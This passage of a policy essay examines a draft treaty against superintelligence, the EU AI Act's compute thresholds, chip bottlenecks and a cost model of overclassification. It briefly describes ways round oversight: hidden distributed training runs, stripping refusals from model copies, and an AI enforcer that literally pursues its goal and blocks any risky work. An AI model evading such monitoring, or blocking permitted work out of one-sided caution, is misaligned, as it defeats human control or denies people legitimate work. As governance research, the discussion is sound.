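If progress were threefold a year, someone could match a training run at the treaty's upper limit without permission in about four years. At tenfold a year, it would take two years. If the ban on research slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than a decade.

These figures assume that if research stayed legal, algorithms would improve as fast under the treaty as without it. They might not, because researchers often need large training runs to test whether a new method works at scale, and the treaty would forbid those runs. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones. A limit on compute would therefore probably stay effective for longer than the table suggests, but relying on it for decades would be too optimistic.

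Scher and colleagues worry even more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which would give some warning. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the neural network design behind most modern language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. They also worry about kinds of AI other than deep learning, the current approach, because these might need so little compute that the limits would hardly affect them.

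The argument makes a good case for restricting some research, but a weaker one for letting a standing committee redefine which research is restricted. The treaty could have fixed its categories and required an amendment to change them. The reply would presumably be that amendments are too slow. If someone published an idea comparable to the transformer tomorrow and it fell outside the categories, researchers all over the world would have it before governments had agreed on a date to meet.

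### The earlier version

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came out in September 2025, two months before the version by Scher and colleagues. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same compute limits as the later version but much broader rules on research.

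Under *Article VIII* of this earlier text, any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models counts as restricted if it would improve the models' capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Training methods optimized for widely available or consumer hardware are also restricted, as is all research into "artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning", whether or not anyone thinks it could lead to superintelligence. A student who worked on a new kind of logic-based software for planning delivery routes would probably be doing restricted research, though officials might only monitor it. The article has no exemption for medicine or any other application.

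Two months later, Scher and colleagues replaced the blanket rule with one based on what the research would lead to. They still mention other research that the treaty might one day have to restrict, including AI built on hand-written rules and connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain. This research would be restricted only if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

The November text restricts less than the September text but requires more judgement. Under the September text, an official could often classify a project from its title. The official now has to predict whether the project would "significantly" raise general capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, and the text sets no numerical threshold for either. The research rules consist almost entirely of qualitative language, although Scher and colleagues, in their notes on the training limits, recommend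 numerical caps because they prevent disputes over how to interpret such language.

The institutions also changed between the book's treaty and the later draft. The book's treaty has an Executive Council of 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and it takes most decisions by majority. When an emergency change expires after thirty days, the Council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then votes. A formal amendment passes only if every member country accepts it, or if none objects within 90 days of the Council recommending it. A group of smaller countries could therefore resist a restriction that both superpowers wanted, which they couldn't do under the later draft. But a majority could also impose a restriction on the United States or China against its will, and neither country seems likely to sign a treaty that allows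 this.

The earlier text has no whitelist. Developers in the middle band must still report their plans, but they may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period any number of times, and governments can appeal if the delay becomes excessive. The earlier text restricts the invention of new training techniques more than the later draft does, but it gives developers more freedom to try them in training.

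### A method for medical scans under both texts

Suppose researchers at a hospital in Lyon invent a way to train an AI to find tumours using 500 labelled scans instead of 10,000. They have no interest in superintelligence. They test the method with small models on a few ordinary computers, using far less than 10²² FLOP, so neither treaty requires permission for the training itself.

They appear to be safe under the November text, which allows and even encourages research on a specific application such as medical diagnosis, provided that it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. So the Research Controls division would have to find out why the method works. If it relies on the fact that the left side of the body looks much like the right, it will be of little use except for scans. If it is a general way of learning from fewer examples, it might help to train a language model too. Scher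 and colleagues are particularly concerned about such methods. They point out that present AI systems need far more data than people do, which suggests that someone could find much better algorithms.

An obvious test is to see whether the method still works on a language model. But that experiment might itself be restricted research, so the hospital would be unwise to do it without asking. The division could arrange the experiment itself, or could guess from the description. If the division decided that the method was dangerous, the hospital could no longer publish it or teach it to other hospitals. The draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries like this one.

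If the hospital wanted to train a larger model, above 10²² FLOP, the inspectors would have to refuse until the Technical Body added its method to the whitelist, unless the hospital obtained special permission. The Technical Body can grant exceptions for medical technology, and these may allow very large runs or make approval the default. But the clause about exceptions doesn't mention the whitelist, so it is unclear whether a medical exception would be enough for an unlisted method.

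Under the September text, the researchers would have trouble much sooner. If frontier developers use the same general kind of training algorithm, any improvement in efficiency would make the work restricted, whatever its purpose. If the hospital had designed the method to run on ordinary computers, as a hospital short of money might, that would be a second reason to restrict it. The treaty's exceptions for medical technology apply only to training runs and need a two-thirds majority of the Council. At best, officials would class the work as controlled and let it continue under supervision.

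Patients would probably do better under the later version. Most medical AI would remain unrestricted, and the division would examine only methods that seemed useful beyond medicine. But hospitals and AI companies often use the same kinds of algorithm, so there could be many such methods, and researchers might not know in advance which ones the division would want to see.

### How narrow is the power?

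Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and aren't excited about proposing it, but they present it as necessary to prevent superintelligence. They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, though they may have to be somewhat broad within it. Their draft centralizes only the functions they think must be central, such as maintaining the limits on research, and leaves most of the checking to member countries. They also worry that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions with little benefit, and offer the Council's review as protection.

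The hope that the treaty will spare other fields is least convincing for chips. The treaty restricts advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips, because new methods might let someone make chips that nobody tracks. The paper says elsewhere that some of the same manufacturing processes also produce smartphone chips, but that inspectors could tell the finished products apart. Research would be harder to separate, because a process improvement developed for phone chips might also benefit AI chips. The division could class such research as controlled instead of banned, but it would then be supervising a large part of the semiconductor industry's research.

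The agreement also defines artificial intelligence broadly, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. The drafters concede that this may be too broad and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers. They are reluctant to narrow it much, because a definition limited to today's methods would encourage researchers to develop something that fell just outside it. This worry is reasonable, but such a broad definition leaves most of the restraint to the people who apply it.

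The Council's veto protects the United States and China from harmful restrictions better than it protects everyone else. It could also make the treaty too weak. If American companies led in using a new algorithm that looked dangerous, the American government might veto a lasting ban on it, and China might do the same for a method in which it led. Each could also trade its consent for unrelated concessions.

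## Does the danger lie in particular technologies or in general-purpose capabilities?

The draft agreement targets only superintelligence, but its rules extend to chip factories, training methods and possibly the way a hospital reads scans. Whether any mandate to prevent catastrophe would expand like this depends on whether the danger lies in particular technologies or in general-purpose capabilities.

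Many of the feared catastrophes would come from enabling capabilities, which are general-purpose tools or methods that make many other things easier, some of them catastrophic. The main examples are DNA synthesis, computing and general AI models. An enforcer can block a particular invention, such as a nerve agent or a strain of smallpox, without affecting much else, because few people need it. To stop the catastrophic uses of a general-purpose tool, the enforcer has to control the tool itself or watch the people who use it.

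### The same bomb in two worlds

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, the physicist Leo Szilard, who in real life thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realizes that glass, metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. He persuades the American government to act. If the government shuts down university physics to keep the secret, it can't explain why to the public without revealing it. The physicists who lost their jobs speculate about the danger, and some guess correctly. Scientists in other countries work it out for themselves.

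The alternative is to confiscate the ingredients. Bostrom thinks confiscating metal would be hopeless because civilization depends on it, and bits of glass would remain for a long time after a ban. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the government would need paid informants, frequent raids on private homes and punishments as harsh as execution on the spot.

In the real world a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so governments can guard those materials without restricting glaziers. An enforcer told to stop people from setting off nuclear bombs would have the same narrow mandate in both worlds, which differ only in their physics. The founders wouldn't know which world they lived in until somebody made the discovery, so they can't guarantee a narrow jurisdiction just by writing a narrow purpose.

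The danger in biology seems to lie somewhere between particular technologies and general-purpose capabilities. Bostrom advises people to think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. He is also suspicious of many refinements that let amateurs do what once took a professional laboratory, and doubts that glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the risk. These concerns cover a good part of the tools used in biotechnology.

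The economist Robin Hanson questions the trend behind such worries, that small groups can do more damage than before. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this, whether for guns, germs or computer hacking. He adds a comment by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked in 2018 and found no strong trend. On an index of lethality per dollar, Sandberg put the AK-47 level with nuclear weapons, and the heavier weapons also need large support teams. Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law.

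He has a point about the law, since a world of exploding glass is a poor model for most of biotechnology. The missing trend is less reassuring, because Bostrom fears a single discovery that breaks with the past, and a smooth record up to that point wouldn't rule it out. Still, anyone who wants to control a tool because of what it might make possible should be able to name the danger and explain how the tool would contribute to it.

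### How to measure a general AI model

Regulators can measure plutonium by the kilogram, but a general AI model has no obvious equivalent measure. Regulators therefore use proxies, mainly the computing used in training, the abilities that tests reveal, and how widely people use the model.

Training compute, the proxy in the draft agreement, can be known before training starts. Measured capability is closer to what matters, but testers need a finished model, and by then somebody could steal or release it. Deployment, which includes the number of users and the tools and systems the model can operate, is very useful for judging harms that grow with the audience, such as mass manipulation, but much less useful for judging the danger of instructions for making a pathogen, which need only one reader.

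The European Union's AI Act classifies high-risk systems by their intended use, such as credit scoring, but it judges general-purpose models mainly by what they can do. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine, which could go into a civilian or a military aircraft.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the upper limit in the draft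 agreement on superintelligence.

In 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an Austrian regulator's estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open model, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover only models that are general as well as large. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules however much computing went into it. Other models would not normally count as general-purpose if they were trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP and raised it tenfold in the final version, so even setting the lower boundary took some judgement.

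Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the proof must concern the model's capabilities. If the Commission isn't convinced, the classification stands.

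The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the compute line. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. *Recital 111*, which explains the reasoning behind the rules, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's science service has published an outside study of the number of users as a criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues. A developer can ask for reassessment six months after a designation if it has new reasons, and the Commission can rewrite the criteria in the annex.

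According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the classification obliges the developer to test the model, including by trying to misuse it, to assess and reduce its risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model from cyberattack. It doesn't ban the model. A narrow enforcer would want the power to stop the model altogether, so a mistaken classification would harm the developer much more.

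### A threshold that follows the leaders

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that some were about safety and security, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about copyright and training data. In October the Commission was reviewing replies. The requests don't imply that anyone broke the law.

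Some people already think the threshold is out of date. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments that took effect in July postponed other rules but did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. The consolidated text from that month still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

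Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", but it is less clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the threshold is meant to single out those models, it should rise as training runs get larger. But it should fall as algorithms improve if the purpose is to catch every model that could do a certain amount of harm.

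An enforcer against catastrophe would have to cover any model with dangerous capabilities, even one that is no longer among the most advanced. A model that could help somebody make a pandemic virus in 2026 would be just as helpful in 2030, when other models might be far more advanced. The European Commission could still designate an old model individually, but only if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the high-impact class, which is defined by the most advanced models at the time. The word "impact" leaves some room to argue that an old model qualifies. This ambiguity is less of a problem in a system meant to supervise a few leading companies than in one meant to prevent a pandemic.

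### Where compute misleads

Recital 111 calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Barnett of MIRI, examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. It describes several developments that would make training compute a less accurate approximation.

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, but Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take less than 2 × 10²³ next year, just above the threshold at which the European guidelines treat a model as general-purpose. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, worries that a new paradigm could make compute limits useless, though he considers this more speculative.

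Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after the main run. The European total includes it, along with computing used to generate artificial training data, as long as it happens before deployment. But a threshold counts every operation equally, and a small amount of well-chosen training can change what a model can do more than its share of the total suggests. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when other people modify a model later, the modification generally counts under the guidelines only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, though stripping out a model's safeguards would presumably take far less.

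A model can also become more capable without further training if it works for longer on each problem, as current "reasoning" models do. The training total doesn't include this inference-time computing, so two people could get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how many chips they can afford. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of it might require large clusters, which the authorities would already be monitoring. If smaller clusters are enough, the authorities would have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them.

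Distributed training causes a different problem. If a developer spreads one run over many small clusters, total compute is still as good a guide to capability, but perhaps no one can add it up. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, and intelligence agencies could search for hidden runs. These precautions are sensible if a secret training run could end in catastrophe, but the enforcer would then have to deal with internet providers and the owners of fairly modest computers, few of whom have anything to do with advanced AI.

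### One dangerous skill in a general model

Testing for a dangerous skill seems more direct. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model from 2026, is unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Mondaq, this skill appears to come from its broader ability with software, since a model that understands complex programs can both find and fix their weaknesses. Some people claim that users without security training could build working attacks with it. If so, this is an example of the trend that Hanson could not find, though only one example. Anthropic said it would restrict access to selected partners to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt.

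OpenAI did something similar in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it classified its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its safety framework. It still released the model, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI assessed one ability of a general-purpose model and restricted it while leaving the rest available. This is about as narrow as control over a general tool can be, and an enforcer could require something similar of every developer. However, it works only while the model stays on the company's computers, because anyone who has a copy can try to remove the refusals. Removing the skill itself would be harder. If finding and fixing software flaws are much the same skill, removing it would probably make the model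 worse at ordinary programming.

Barnett would classify models more broadly. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause a catastrophe directly or give substantial help in developing a model that can. A model also qualifies if somebody could modify it to do either. This is reasonable, because a model that automates AI research could soon produce a dangerous successor. But a model that is very good at assisting research might then qualify without having any dangerous skills of its own.

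The definition is also hard to apply. Barnett says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could by itself set off dangerous AI development. He therefore recommends acting early. An enforcer that took this advice would classify general models largely on suspicion, at least until the tests improved.

### Can an enforcer guard a bottleneck instead?

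If every dangerous use of a general tool depends on something scarce, perhaps the enforcer can guard only the scarce thing and let people do as they like with the rest.

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for this reply. Universities teach nuclear physics openly, yet Bostrom notes that only nine states have the bomb and that no other group is believed ever to have had one. He gives treaties part of the credit, but the difficulty of making fissile material must also matter a lot. This bottleneck has worked better against terrorists than against governments.

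DNA synthesis has no natural bottleneck of this kind, but governments could create one. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that biologists wouldn't need their own synthesizers. The enforcer could then monitor legal synthesis by watching only these companies and the orders they accept. But it would have to stop everyone else from owning a synthesizer, even as the machines became cheaper. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in existing controls on laboratories. Countries don't coordinate them, so a would-be attacker can look for the country with the laxest controls. The controls also focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technology increasingly matter more. A global enforcer could fix the first weakness but not the second, because it couldn't lock up methods the way it can lock up samples.

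Advanced AI chips are already a bottleneck. A few factories make nearly all of them, and Barnett points out that a handful of suppliers provide the specialized memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Under Barnett's plan, people could keep using existing AI models while inspectors watched for forbidden training runs.

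Barnett would preserve this bottleneck by using export controls to stop chip-making equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to cooperate. He would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing over the internet instead. These restrictions are narrower than controlling everything people do with computers, but a country that wanted its own chip factories might still consider them broad, because they determine who may enter one of the world's most important industries.

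The bottleneck could still fail. Smugglers could move chips without leaving records, and governments that expected a ban could stockpile them or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The total number of hidden chips matters more than the share, since a dangerous training run would need only one large enough secret cluster. Barnett thinks control would be hard to regain once chips had spread widely. He is less worried about a new way of making chips without giant factories, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

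Even perfect control of the chip supply would protect people mainly before a dangerous model existed. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

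Bostrom expects restrictions on materials to fail when too much of the economy needs those materials, or when they are already everywhere by the time someone discovers the dangerous use. He also thinks some dangerous technologies would require special equipment and expert users for their first few years, giving governments time to prepare other defences. With AI, that period could end the day someone published a model's weights. An enforcer that still wanted to stop people from using the model would have to find and monitor small computing clusters all over the world, including many bought for harmless purposes.

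## How sure must the enforcer be, and why might it classify too much?

If tests cannot settle whether a general-purpose tool is dangerous, the enforcer has to act on a probability. The probability it should require depends on how much harm would come from classifying a safe tool as dangerous, and how much from classifying a dangerous one as safe.

### A rule for blocking

Suppose that p is the probability that a new technology will cause a catastrophe if the enforcer allows it. If the enforcer allows a dangerous technology, the world suffers a loss L. If it blocks a harmless one, the world forgoes a benefit B. The expected cost of allowing the technology is therefore pL, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p)B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

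p > B/(B + L)

If L and B are equal, the enforcer should block a technology only if it is more likely than not to be catastrophic. If L is a million times B, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is enough to justify blocking it.

A ratio of a million is quite possible. The threshold in Bostrom's definition is 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. A new treatment that would save 1,200 lives should stay off the market if it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on that scale. For a treatment that would save ten million lives, the maximum acceptable chance rises to about 1 in 120. The enforcer therefore has to estimate how useful a technology is as well as how dangerous it is.

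It would be very hard to show that any technology's risk is below one in a million, because experts make mistakes more often than that. The physicists who misjudged the Castle Bravo test were among the best in the world. Suppose one safety analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, and one such error in a hundred conceals a real catastrophe. Then even if an analysis puts the risk at zero, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, ten times the threshold.

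The rule also treats each decision as final, although an enforcer could sometimes wait and learn more.

### A hundred false alarms for one hit

Catastrophic technologies are presumably rare, so even an accurate test will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 proposals a year, one of which is catastrophic. The enforcer's test catches 99 per cent of dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. It will probably catch the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 100 safe ones. A flagged proposal therefore has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous.

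The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Share of safe proposals wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | Chance that a flagged proposal is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 1% | about 100 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 1 in 2 |

One catastrophic proposal a year is surely too high an estimate, since humanity has survived so far without an enforcer. If there were one a century, the test with a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each dangerous proposal it caught.

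A high number of false alarms doesn't prove that the enforcer is making a mistake. If L is a million times B, a 1 in 102 chance of catastrophe is far above the threshold, and the enforcer should block every flagged proposal. But by the same reasoning it should also block every proposal that passes the test, which most people would not accept. In the original example, the test misses one dangerous case in a hundred, so a proposal that passes still has about a 1.01 in a million chance of being dangerous, which is just over the threshold.

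Adding up the expected losses confirms this. Blocking only the flagged proposals loses about 100B through false alarms and leaves a 1 per cent chance of losing L, for an expected loss of 10,000B. Blocking all 10,000 proposals loses 9,999B, slightly less than the combined total of about 10,100B.

The mistake here is most likely in B. Adding up the benefits of separate proposals understates the loss from blocking them all, because inventions build on one another, and a complete halt would bring the permanent stagnation that Bostrom fears. An enforcer that looked at one proposal at a time would never count this loss, and could bring about a general halt without anyone having decided on one.

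### One-sided mandates and frightened officials

Overclassification means restricting more than the mandate, correctly applied, would require. An enforcer could therefore block far too much without overclassifying anything, if the mandate is faulty. An authority told only to block catastrophic technologies has no instruction to count B. With B set to zero, the rule's threshold is also zero, so any danger at all justifies a ban. Both a conscientious committee and an AI system that pursued the goal literally would reach this result.

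The founders could tell the enforcer to weigh benefits, or write a minimum probability into the mandate. Weighing benefits would give the enforcer a much larger job, because it would have to estimate B for everything from new batteries to new ways of editing genes, and so forecast the value of most of what scientists do. A fixed probability avoids this, but would apply the same threshold to a cure for malaria and a glow-in-the-dark house plant, despite their very different benefits.

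The enforcer may also classify too much because its officials care less about L and B than about what happens to them. Let m be the harm to an official from a miss, such as a public inquiry and the end of her career, and let f be the harm to her from a false alarm, perhaps an angry letter from a laboratory. She will block when p > f/(f + m). If nobody complains about false alarms, f is zero and she will block whenever p is above zero.

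An official who suffers more for a miss than for a false alarm can be too strict or too lax, depending on the size of the danger, though people usually assume she will be too strict. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times worse for her than a false alarm, so she blocks anything with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If a technology's potential loss is 100 times its benefit, the right threshold is about 1 in 100, and she is ten times too strict. If the potential loss is a million times the benefit, the right threshold is about 1 in a million, and she is a thousand times too lax. Her own loss doesn't grow with the number of deaths, because she can lose her job only once, and after the worst catastrophes there may be nobody left to dismiss her.

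Fear of blame should therefore cause overclassification mainly where dangers are moderate or officials face no consequences for false alarms. An AI enforcer would have no career to protect, but its designers could give it the same bias by training it on records of past decisions that include missed dangers but leave out false alarms.

### Evidence from drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a smaller version of the enforcer's problem. It can approve a useless or harmful drug (a miss) or reject a good one (a false alarm).

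Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA found within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. A law passed that year removed the deadline and also required proof that the drug worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, so Congress tightened the rules in response to harm that had occurred mostly in other countries.

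American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of this fall the law caused, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It implied that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law. He fitted the model to only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain also suggests that the law contributed to the fall. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

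He estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a page on a website critical of the agency, adds that he found little sign of a fall in the proportion of ineffective drugs. But his article leaves out the law's effects on safety, and safety would be an enforcer's whole purpose. It also measures the effect of a stricter law, so it cannot show whether officials applied that law too strictly.

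Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, come closer to testing the threshold rule. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. For 25 leading causes of death in the United States, the pair calculated what that chance should be to minimize the expected harm to patients. They assumed that a drug was as likely to work as not and that a useless one would have side effects. On a scale where 1 is death, they put the average harm of medical side effects at 0.07 and took the severity of each disease from national health data.

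Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, about ten times the harm of the side effects, so it makes sense to risk approving many useless drugs to avoid rejecting a good one. The best threshold is 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver. Prostate cancer has a severity of only 0.05, partly because good treatments already exist, and its best threshold is 1.2 per cent. The FDA's standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

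Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from an official's threshold to the beliefs it implies. One version of the standard 2.5 per cent trial, for example, would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. People could check an enforcer in the same way. If it blocked everything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, it would be acting as though the loss were 999 times the benefit, and its critics could argue about whether that ratio was right.

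Critics of the FDA usually attribute its caution to fear of blame. According to the Foundation for Economic Education's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a free-market policy institute, gives the same explanation, and both cite the work on the 25 diseases in support. The explanation is plausible, but an agency that feared blame would presumably be strictest about drugs that millions of people take, and the five diseases for which the standard is too lax are all common. Habit explains the pattern at least as well. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the conventional error rates came from manufacturing, where inspectors used them to test the quality of goods.

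Companies also decide which drugs to submit. A company that privately expects its drug to fail has good reason not to spend tens of millions of dollars on trials, so the FDA sees fewer bad drugs than it otherwise would. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models these incentives, using $50 million as a cautious figure for the cost of the final trials, and concludes that the FDA should loosen its standard in one of the cases it considers. A narrow enforcer would get less of this help, because costly applications might discourage people who doubted their own inventions but not those who wrongly believed that a catastrophic technology was safe.

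### Evidence from official secrets

American officials who classify government documents resemble the enforcer more closely in one respect, since they are meant to prevent harm to national security and outsiders can't easily check their decisions. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises official secrecy, audited ten unrelated efforts in which agencies had withdrawn at least 25,315 records from public access. In a sample of 1,353 records, it found that 64 per cent clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24 per cent were clearly inappropriate withdrawals and 12 per cent were questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006).

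The audit covered only records that somebody had picked out for removal, so the federation overreaches in treating it as a snapshot of secrecy throughout the government. The audit is also evidence that officials failed to protect material that should have been secret. They had declassified much of the material in the 64 per cent some years earlier, and anybody could have read it in the meantime.

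Newer figures are harder to interpret. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that inspectors found errors in 34 per cent of 161 classified documents from five agencies. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure doesn't measure how often documents are overclassified, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* complains that the Defense Department's inspector general had no generally accepted definition of overclassification when he reviewed the problem, and mostly checked procedures.

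A panel of senior officials hears appeals from people who want documents released. In fiscal 2024 it ruled on 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and six in part and upholding the agencies on seven. One of the appeals, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had been filed in 2014. Since people mainly appeal when they think an agency is wrong, the case for secrecy is probably stronger for most classified documents than for these. The panel also heard one challenge from an official with access to the secret, and rejected it. Officials can settle such challenges inside their own agencies, but one in a year suggests that few insiders think it worthwhile to bring a complaint about excessive secrecy to the panel.

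The panel decided 14 appeals that year and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, ruling on them all would take more than 80 years, although the panel also closes some without a ruling. By August 2026 the backlog was still above 1,200, and more than half of it came from agencies missing their own deadlines, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An agency keeps the secret while it delays its answer. Under the office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), the panel can send cases with missed deadlines back to the agency with a new deadline of up to a year, and agencies must rewrite their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings.

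These guides matter because most classification decisions apply earlier ones to new material. Price (2017), in *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, reports that in fiscal 2016 officials made 39,240 original decisions to classify something and 55.2 million "derivative" ones, in which they reused classified information in a new document or message. That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one. A ban on a research method could spread in the same way, as laboratories and journals applied it to every project that resembled the first.

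### When blocking is the dangerous choice

Secrecy can also harm the security it is supposed to protect. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress, describes in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) a discussion of how overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The members were worried about ordinary defence as well as public trust.

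The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that precautions create risks of their own. Someone who forbids a technology because it might cause a disaster must also ask whether it might have prevented one. If so, the simple threshold rule leaves out a very large benefit. A blocked vaccine method might have stopped a pandemic, and a blocked AI model might have found the flaw in a power station's software before an attacker did.

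To include this, let r be the amount by which the technology, if harmless, would reduce the chance of some other catastrophe, also with a loss of L. Blocking a harmless technology now forgoes B + rL instead of B, so the enforcer should block when:

p > (B + rL)/(B + rL + L)

Dividing both costs by L shows that the enforcer should block a technology when p/(1 − p) is greater than B/L + r. When L is very large, B/L is close to zero, so the size of the catastrophe hardly matters. The decision then depends mainly on whether the technology would add more risk than it removed.

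Suppose again that L is a million times B, and that a new method of studying viruses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the original rule, the enforcer should block it, since the risk is ten times the threshold. But if the method would also cut the chance of a natural pandemic of the same size by 2 in 100,000, the enforcer should allow it. The break-even point is a reduction of about 9 in a million, below which the enforcer should still block the method.

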